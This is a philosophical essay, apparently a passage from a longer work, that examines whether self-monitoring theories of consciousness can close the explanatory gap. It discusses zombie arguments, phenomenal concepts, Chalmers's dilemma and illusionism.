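Before people knew about molecules, they knew heat by what it does. It makes us feel warm, expands the mercury in a thermometer and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do all this, which leaves nothing about heat to explain. The firing of C-fibres explains what pain does in much the same way. A sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite the fibres, which make the person pull away. But pain also has a feel, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing feels this way rather than some other way.

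A defender of self-monitoring holds that the look of scarlet is the monitor's registering of a certain position on a map of color similarities. Scarlet's position near crimson explains why the two look alike, but not why registering a position should have a look at all, or why registering this position should have the look of scarlet.

Levine thinks that functional descriptions leave the same gap as descriptions of C-fibres, since we can still ask why whatever does the job of pain should feel as pain does. On his view, then, defining the monitor by its job rather than its tissue does not close the gap. He mentions functionalists who hold that the right organisation makes a creature conscious, while the material that does the job determines the particular quality. A self-monitoring theorist could say this too, but could then no longer use the map to explain why an experience has its particular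 character.

Another response is that science always ends in facts it cannot explain. No known law explains why the gravitational constant has the value it does, yet few people feel that physics has left something out. Levine replies that consciousness seems to occur only in highly organised systems, and it would be odd for a basic fact of nature to appear at that level. I expect most materialists to agree, because they became materialists partly to avoid basic facts about minds.

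The gap also makes it hard to find out which physical or functional claim is true. Levine imagines aliens with hydraulic nervous systems who behave as if in pain when their "D-valves" open. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel none, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, in which case they do feel pain. All the evidence from human beings fits both claims. A theory of monitoring faces the same problem with the network of 219 units that bets on its own answers, because we cannot learn from studies of people how similar to a human monitor a system must be to have experience.

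Levine did not conclude that materialism is false, because pain could be a brain process even though we don't understand how. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, in his later work he increasingly questions whether physicalism can close the gap, and moves towards the view that experience is a new feature that emerges from physical systems.

### A twin with the same monitor

*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) describes an argument from the gap to a conclusion about the world. The argument uses *zombies*, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to conscious beings but not conscious. When the woman's zombie twin looks at the scarlet card, her neurons produce the pattern (8, 4, 0, 0). Her monitor registers the pattern and she says "it looks scarlet", but seeing the card doesn't feel like anything to her.

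Let $P$ be the complete physical truth about the world and $Q$ some truth about experience, for example that the card looks scarlet to the woman. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, sets out Chalmers's argument in this form:

1. It is conceivable that $P$ is true and $Q$ is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

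Here "conceivable" means at least that we cannot rule the situation out by reasoning alone, as we can a married bachelor. If physicalism is true, the physical facts determine all the others, as the positions of the dots in a newspaper photograph determine what it shows. If the zombie twin is possible, the physical facts do not determine whether anyone feels anything.

The self-monitoring account is easier to refute than physicalism. To refute the claim that monitoring is enough for feeling, a critic only has to show that the woman could have a twin with silicon chips in place of neurons, whose monitor does the same job but who feels nothing. A physicalist could accept that such a twin is possible and say that feeling requires living tissue. Fleming could accept it too, because he thinks that his kind of monitoring is necessary for awareness but perhaps not sufficient. To challenge all three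 views, a critic would need a possible twin who matches the woman atom for atom and still feels nothing.

Most physicalists who find zombies conceivable reject the second premise. People can apparently conceive of heat without moving molecules, yet if heat is the motion of molecules, neither could exist without the other. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that someone who tries to imagine this is really imagining something else that produces the same sensations of warmth. But this explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Physicalists who hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible therefore need a different explanation of why we can conceive of them.

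### The problem of the rock

Alvin Goldman and Leopold Stubenberg raised a simpler difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of the rock. A rock does not become conscious when someone sees it or thinks about it, so why should a perception become conscious when the person who has it becomes aware of it?

Critics objected that being aware of a rock does not make the rock conscious. Lycan answered that only mental states can be conscious, and a rock is not a mental state. This is true, but it explains only why the rock does not become conscious. It does not explain how monitoring a mental state makes that state conscious.

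The Encyclopedia adds that an inner sense would help to explain how experience could involve a point of view. Seeing a rock gives the rock a subjective aspect of a sort, because a hiker sees it from one side and sees its colour but not its mass. An inner sense would likewise present a perception in one particular way. However, a camera also records a rock from one side, so a point of view in this sense is not enough to give experience a feel.

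Van Gulick and Gennaro give a better answer by pointing out that a perception, unlike a rock, can become part of a larger mental state that includes the awareness of it. They at least identify something that awareness does to a perception. Rosenthal cannot use this answer as easily, because he treats the perception and the thought about it as separate states.

The unconscious steps of problem-solving, which Rosenthal thinks something monitors, are a more troublesome example than the critics' rock. These steps are mental states, so Lycan's answer does not apply to them, yet monitoring does not make them felt. Rosenthal can say that the person is not aware of *herself* as being in those states. But then the explanation of feeling depends on this special kind of awareness, and we need to know what it adds.

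If Brown is right that the higher-order state is the one that feels like something, then awareness does not have to make either the rock or the perception conscious. He still has to explain why representing oneself as seeing scarlet should feel like something when representing a rock does not.

### A gap between concepts

Many physicalists accept that there is an explanatory gap but trace it to the way we think about experience. Stoljar named this approach the *phenomenal concept strategy*. A *phenomenal concept* is a concept of an experience that we apply by having or recalling that experience. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet argue that such concepts are *isolated*, meaning that no reasoning leads to them from concepts of physics, functions or what a state represents.

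A monitor would give people concepts like this. Someone can learn to recognise a kind of cactus on sight without knowing any botany. Similarly, the woman's monitor produces the same output whenever the scarlet pattern occurs, and she learns to think "that again". She applies this concept, *S*, directly, without using any idea of neurons, maps or monitors, so her use of *S* doesn't connect it with them. She could understand a complete description of her own brain and still think, "All that might happen without *S*."

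She would make no logical mistake. But if *S* refers to the monitor's registering of scarlet, what she imagines is impossible. Similarly, someone who does not know that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet can imagine a comet destroying one and missing the other.

The same isolation accounts for other puzzling thoughts that the Stanford Encyclopedia lists. People can suppose that a certain feeling of pain might occur in someone it did not bother, or that someone might behave exactly as they do when in pain without ever having that feeling. The isolation also accounts for the explanatory gap, because an explanation in terms of monitoring never reaches *S* and so always seems to stop short.

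The strategy suits some monitors better than others. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, Carruthers argued that neither first-order theories nor Rosenthal's theory could adequately account for recognitional concepts of experience. Recognising something usually requires perceiving it. The woman can recognise a card because she perceives it, and to recognise her *experience* of the card, she seems to need something like a perception of that experience. An inner sense would provide this, and so would the second content that Carruthers used to attribute to perceptions.

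Recognition cannot be the full explanation, though. When Jackson's Mary sees red for the first time, she can think "so this is what it is like" about an experience she has never had before. One can only recognise what one has already experienced, so *3. Reducing the Phenomenal* abandons the recognitional account.

Other versions avoid the problem. On one, phenomenal concepts work like the word "now". Someone who knows the whole railway timetable might still not know which trains have left, because the timetable doesn't include the current time. Similarly, Mary could have complete physical knowledge without knowing "I am in *this* state". Chalmers objects that such ignorance depends on one's position. Someone else with the same physical knowledge couldn't wonder about Mary's "this" in the way she does, but if they had never seen colours, they could still wonder what seeing red is like for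 her. This objection seems right, and it suggests that Mary learns more than how to refer to one of her own states.

Balog prefers a version close to Picciuto's quotational account. She holds that when we think about an experience we are having, the experience is part of the concept we use, so thinking about the look of scarlet in this way always feels like something. This explains why the concept seems to reveal what the experience is like, and why it does so without describing anything physical. It also works for Mary's first experience of red, because she only needs to be having the experience, not to have had it before.

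### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can succeed. Let $C$ be the claim that people have concepts with whatever special feature the physicalist chooses, such as isolation. Let $E$ describe our *epistemic situation*, meaning which of our beliefs about experience are true, how well justified they are and whether they are substantive. The physicalist wants $P$ to explain $C$, and $C$ to explain $E$. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a zombie twin who lacks the special concepts.

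One strategy explains the gap between physical facts and experience by appealing to the concepts a person has of her experiences. If the physical facts do not make it clear why she has these concepts, just as they do not make it clear why she has experiences, then the strategy leaves a second gap to explain.

Now suppose that we cannot conceive of the woman's zombie twin without the special concepts, so the twin has them too. The woman correctly believes that she is conscious, while her twin's corresponding belief seems to be false. Mary learns what red is like when she leaves her black-and-white room, but Zombie Mary seems to have nothing of the kind to learn. Two beings can therefore share the special concepts and still differ in their epistemic situations, so the concepts cannot explain our epistemic situation.

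If we can conceive of $P$ without $E$, then we can conceive of either $P$ without $C$ or $C$ without $E$. In both cases, one of the two explanations fails.

The self-monitoring version faces the second half of the dilemma. A monitor that links a response to an isolated concept is a piece of machinery that the twin also has. Chalmers suggests thinking about it as an engineer would. Suppose a system quotes one of its own states, and the engineer replaces that state with another that has the same effects. We would not expect the replacement to change what the system knows. It could think "I am in this state" before and after, but it would have no access to what either state is like in itself. A theorist could instead define the monitor as something that acquaints the woman with the feel of her response. But then we could conceive of a twin without such a monitor, and the account would face the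 first half of the dilemma.

Carruthers and Veillet deny that the twin's situation differs from ours. They compare her with someone on a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When this person says "water is refreshing", her statement is true of that liquid. The twin's word "conscious" likewise refers to a state that plays the same part in her mind as experience does in ours but has no feel. Chalmers calls such states *schmenomenal*. Mary and Zombie Mary therefore learn equally much, though about different things.

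Chalmers replies that when we imagine a zombie, we imagine a being with no inner life to know about, not one whose inner life is different but just as rich. Carruthers and Veillet answer that the zombie twin can know her states as well as we know ours, but that her states fall short of ours as feelings, so her life is as bleak as we imagined.

Carruthers and Veillet then argue that, since the twin has isolated concepts, she can conceive of a zombie twin of her own, who is physically just like her but lacks "*this*". She will insist that physics leaves something out, and she may even reject the phenomenal concept strategy because she thinks it misses what is special about her. Her concepts explain why she thinks so, since she has no feelings that could explain it. We have the same concepts and say the same things, so they conclude that our concepts explain our thoughts about zombies too.

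This is a powerful argument about what people think and say. It also answers Chalmers's point about Yogis, imaginary people who can directly recognise some of their brain states although these have no feel. Chalmers thinks that a Yogi who learned which brain state she was recognising would have no further question about it, whereas we would still wonder about the nature of redness. But the zombie twin would still wonder too, because she does everything we do, so something physical must be enough to produce the wondering.

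The argument doesn't rule out feelings as part of the explanation in our own case. Two people may hold the same belief for different reasons, as when one sees the rain and the other hears a forecast. Carruthers and Veillet assume that the same explanation probably holds for two beings this similar, which is sensible but not conclusive. They also say that the strategy was never meant to explain consciousness itself. This is a large concession for a defender of self-monitoring, because the account was meant to explain how experience feels and instead explains why people find the feel mysterious.

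Balog accepts both halves of the dilemma but denies that they harm physicalism. If we describe phenomenal concepts in terms of what experience is like, they explain our epistemic situation, but physics does not explain them. If we describe them in physical terms, physics explains them, but they no longer seem to explain our situation. She thinks both descriptions pick out the same facts. If so, Chalmers has found further gaps between descriptions, which her account of phenomenal concepts explains as well as it explained the original one. Papineau also accepts the dilemma.

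Chalmers anticipated this response. He thinks it is the most reasonable response for a physicalist, but says it gives nobody a reason to become a physicalist, because it works only for someone who already has grounds for thinking that a gap in explanation need not reflect a gap in the world. Balog largely agrees, and thinks reasoning alone does not compel either side to give way. That seems fair, and it means the self-monitoring theorist can maintain that registering is the feel of scarlet, but has given no reason to believe it.

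### Whether the demand is too high

Some physicalists think their critics ask for too much. They say an explanation of experience does not have to make the absence of experience inconceivable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is enough to have good reason to believe that monitoring *constitutes* experience, so that once the monitoring is in place, nothing more is needed for the feel to exist.

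Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that even a complete account of the world's particles would not let anyone deduce that water is H₂O by reasoning alone. Reasoning alone can't rule out, for instance, a "ghost water", a non-physical stuff that exists alongside H₂O and does all the same things. Yet nobody complains of an explanatory gap between water and H₂O.

Chalmers disagrees about water. He and Jackson have argued that someone who knew all the facts about the particles, and had unlimited powers of reasoning, could work out the facts about water. He adds that even if they are wrong, we can clearly imagine a zombie, but not a substance that is exactly like water down to the last particle and isn't water. Balog similarly argues that if ghost water existed, the word "water" would refer to it and H₂O together. Even many physicalists think it makes perfect sense to say that a feeling merely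 accompanies a brain process, whereas it makes little sense to say that water merely accompanies H₂O.

I think the physicalists are right that if scientists had strong evidence that the look of scarlet *was* the registering of a place on a map, our ability to imagine otherwise would not be a good reason to reject it. But if we don't require the identity to be impossible to imagine false, the evidence for it matters more. Even a perfect correlation between monitoring and reports of experience would not be enough, because someone who thinks that monitoring *causes* a separate feeling, by a basic law of nature, would predict the same correlation. The main reason to prefer the identity is that it is simpler, since it needs no such law.

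Simplicity doesn't favour monitoring over its rivals, however. Malach could identify the look of scarlet with activity in the visual cortex, and somebody else could identify it with a readiness to react. Experiments that hold the response fixed and change the monitor might help choose between these accounts. They wouldn't answer Levine's question about the aliens and their D-valves, because experiments on humans can only change human monitors.

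### Illusionism

Chalmers distinguishes the phenomenal concept strategy from a bolder one, which uses psychology to explain why people have false beliefs about consciousness. Its most extreme form explains why we think we are conscious when we are not. Frankish's illusionism is a version of the bolder strategy. Illusionists accept that people see, suffer and monitor their own states, and deny only that experiences have the special qualities they seem to have.

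Such an illusion could arise from self-monitoring. Air traffic controllers' screens show each plane as a labelled dot, because controllers need to know where the planes are, not how their engines work. A monitor would also work better if it simplified. From the pattern (8, 4, 0, 0) and the connections behind it, it might pass on only "scarlet, strong, over there". The woman would then find in her experience a simple quality with no parts or mechanism. If she took the monitor's output to be complete, she would conclude that no mechanism could explain that quality.

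The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a theory of this kind about attention. In his view, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of attention, the *attention schema*, much as it controls the arm using a simplified model of the body. Real attention is a competition in which some signals in the brain suppress others. The model leaves out the neurons and the competition, and represents attention as something like an inner grasp of the thing attended to. When people consult the model, they report an awareness that seems to them to have no physical substance.

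The attention schema bears more on the presence question than on the character question. Attending to the scarlet card is much the same as attending to the blue one, so a model of attention could explain why a person claims to be aware of either card. The difference in how the cards look would have to come from what the visual system represents.

A simplified model can leave out details without misleading anyone. People see trees without seeing their cells, for example, and readily accept that trees are made of cells. So illusionists have to explain why we treat what the monitor leaves out as absent, when we don't do this with the cells in trees.

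Explaining this is part of what Chalmers calls the *meta-problem* of consciousness, the problem of why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. It looks more tractable than the original problem because brains do the thinking and saying. It arises for everyone, since even someone who believes in irreducible feelings should want to know what causes people to talk about them.

Illusionists hope that a solution would undermine the belief in such feelings. If a simplified monitor would make us believe in them whether or not they existed, our belief is poor evidence that they do. Chalmers imagines a debate among zombies in which one insists that they are all conscious and another replies that they are conscious only in a functional sense. We naturally side with the second zombie. An illusionist would say that we are having the same debate, and that the second zombie's view is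 also right about us.

However, this reasoning counts only against feelings that are distinct from the monitoring. The best explanation of the woman's belief that there is a card in front of her includes the card, so it supports her belief. If the look of scarlet is the monitor's registering, the explanation of her belief in that look includes the look too. A solution to the meta-problem would therefore suit an illusionist no better than a physicalist who thinks that feelings are real. They would disagree about whether the monitor's simplified description of the response is accurate enough to count as describing something real.

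### Whether seeming is itself a feeling

The obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion of feeling is itself a feeling. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but seeing it as bent is still an experience. Likewise, if it seems to someone that her tooth hurts terribly, she is surely having a terrible experience, whatever is going on in the tooth.

Illusionists reply that "seem" has another sense. When it seems to a juror that a witness is lying, she may just be inclined to judge that he is, without any special feel. On their view, scarlet seems to the woman to have an inexplicable quality only in the sense that her monitor represents it that way and so inclines her to judge that it does. This reply makes illusionism consistent, but it is easier to accept for the claim that scarlet's quality is *inexplicable*, which does sound like a judgment, than for the claim that a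 toothache hurts.

Rosenthal's position is close to illusionism, since he too denies that an experience has any feel beyond how it seems to the person having it. But he calls the result a conscious experience, while illusionists emphasise what the person gets wrong about it. Some of the disagreement may be about how closely a state must match our idea of a feeling to count as one.

The philosopher François Kammerer has asked why this illusion, if it is one, is so much harder to doubt than others. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, but we can easily believe that they are equal. By contrast, people who hear the case for illusionism often struggle to make any sense of the idea that they only seem to be in pain.

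Simplification doesn't explain why our feelings are so hard to doubt. The Müller-Lyer illusion also comes from a process whose details we can't see, yet we can doubt that the lines differ in length. Our lack of an independent way to measure feelings doesn't explain it either. I can't check what my great-grandmother ate on her tenth birthday, but I can easily doubt any story about it.

A better answer might be that the monitor can represent the appearance of pain only as pain. Someone who tries to think "it only seems to me that I am hurting" would then have to represent the seeming in the same way she represents hurting, so her doubt would appear to contradict itself even though it didn't. This could explain why the lines are different, because the brain can represent how long a line looks separately from how long it is. But this answer would still need evidence that the brain works this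 way, and an explanation of why it represents other appearances differently.

### What each view leaves to explain

On Chalmers's view, someone has to find further principles that connect the physical facts to experience. He also has to explain why our beliefs about feeling should be reliable. Purely physical processes make the woman's zombie twin say "it looks scarlet", and the same processes occur in the woman's brain. If she would have said the same words without the feeling, it is puzzling that they report it so reliably.

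Levine argued in 1983 that we lack an account that makes the link between a brain process and its feel intelligible, as chemistry does for heat. Physicalists who attribute this gap to our concepts do not expect anyone to produce such an account. Balog thinks that understanding consciousness might be beyond us, however ingenious we are. These physicalists still need evidence that phenomenal concepts refer to monitoring rather than to some other physical process. Those who think the demand for such an account is too high need the same evidence, and they must also say how far the identity between monitoring and experience extends, for example whether it covers a silicon twin or a network that bets.

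Illusionists deny that seeing scarlet has a feel, but they still have to explain how a monitor produces the conviction that it does, and why that conviction is so strong. They should also explain why suffering matters as much as it does. If pain is awful partly because of how a monitor represents it, they have to locate the badness of pain in the representation itself or in what pain does to people.
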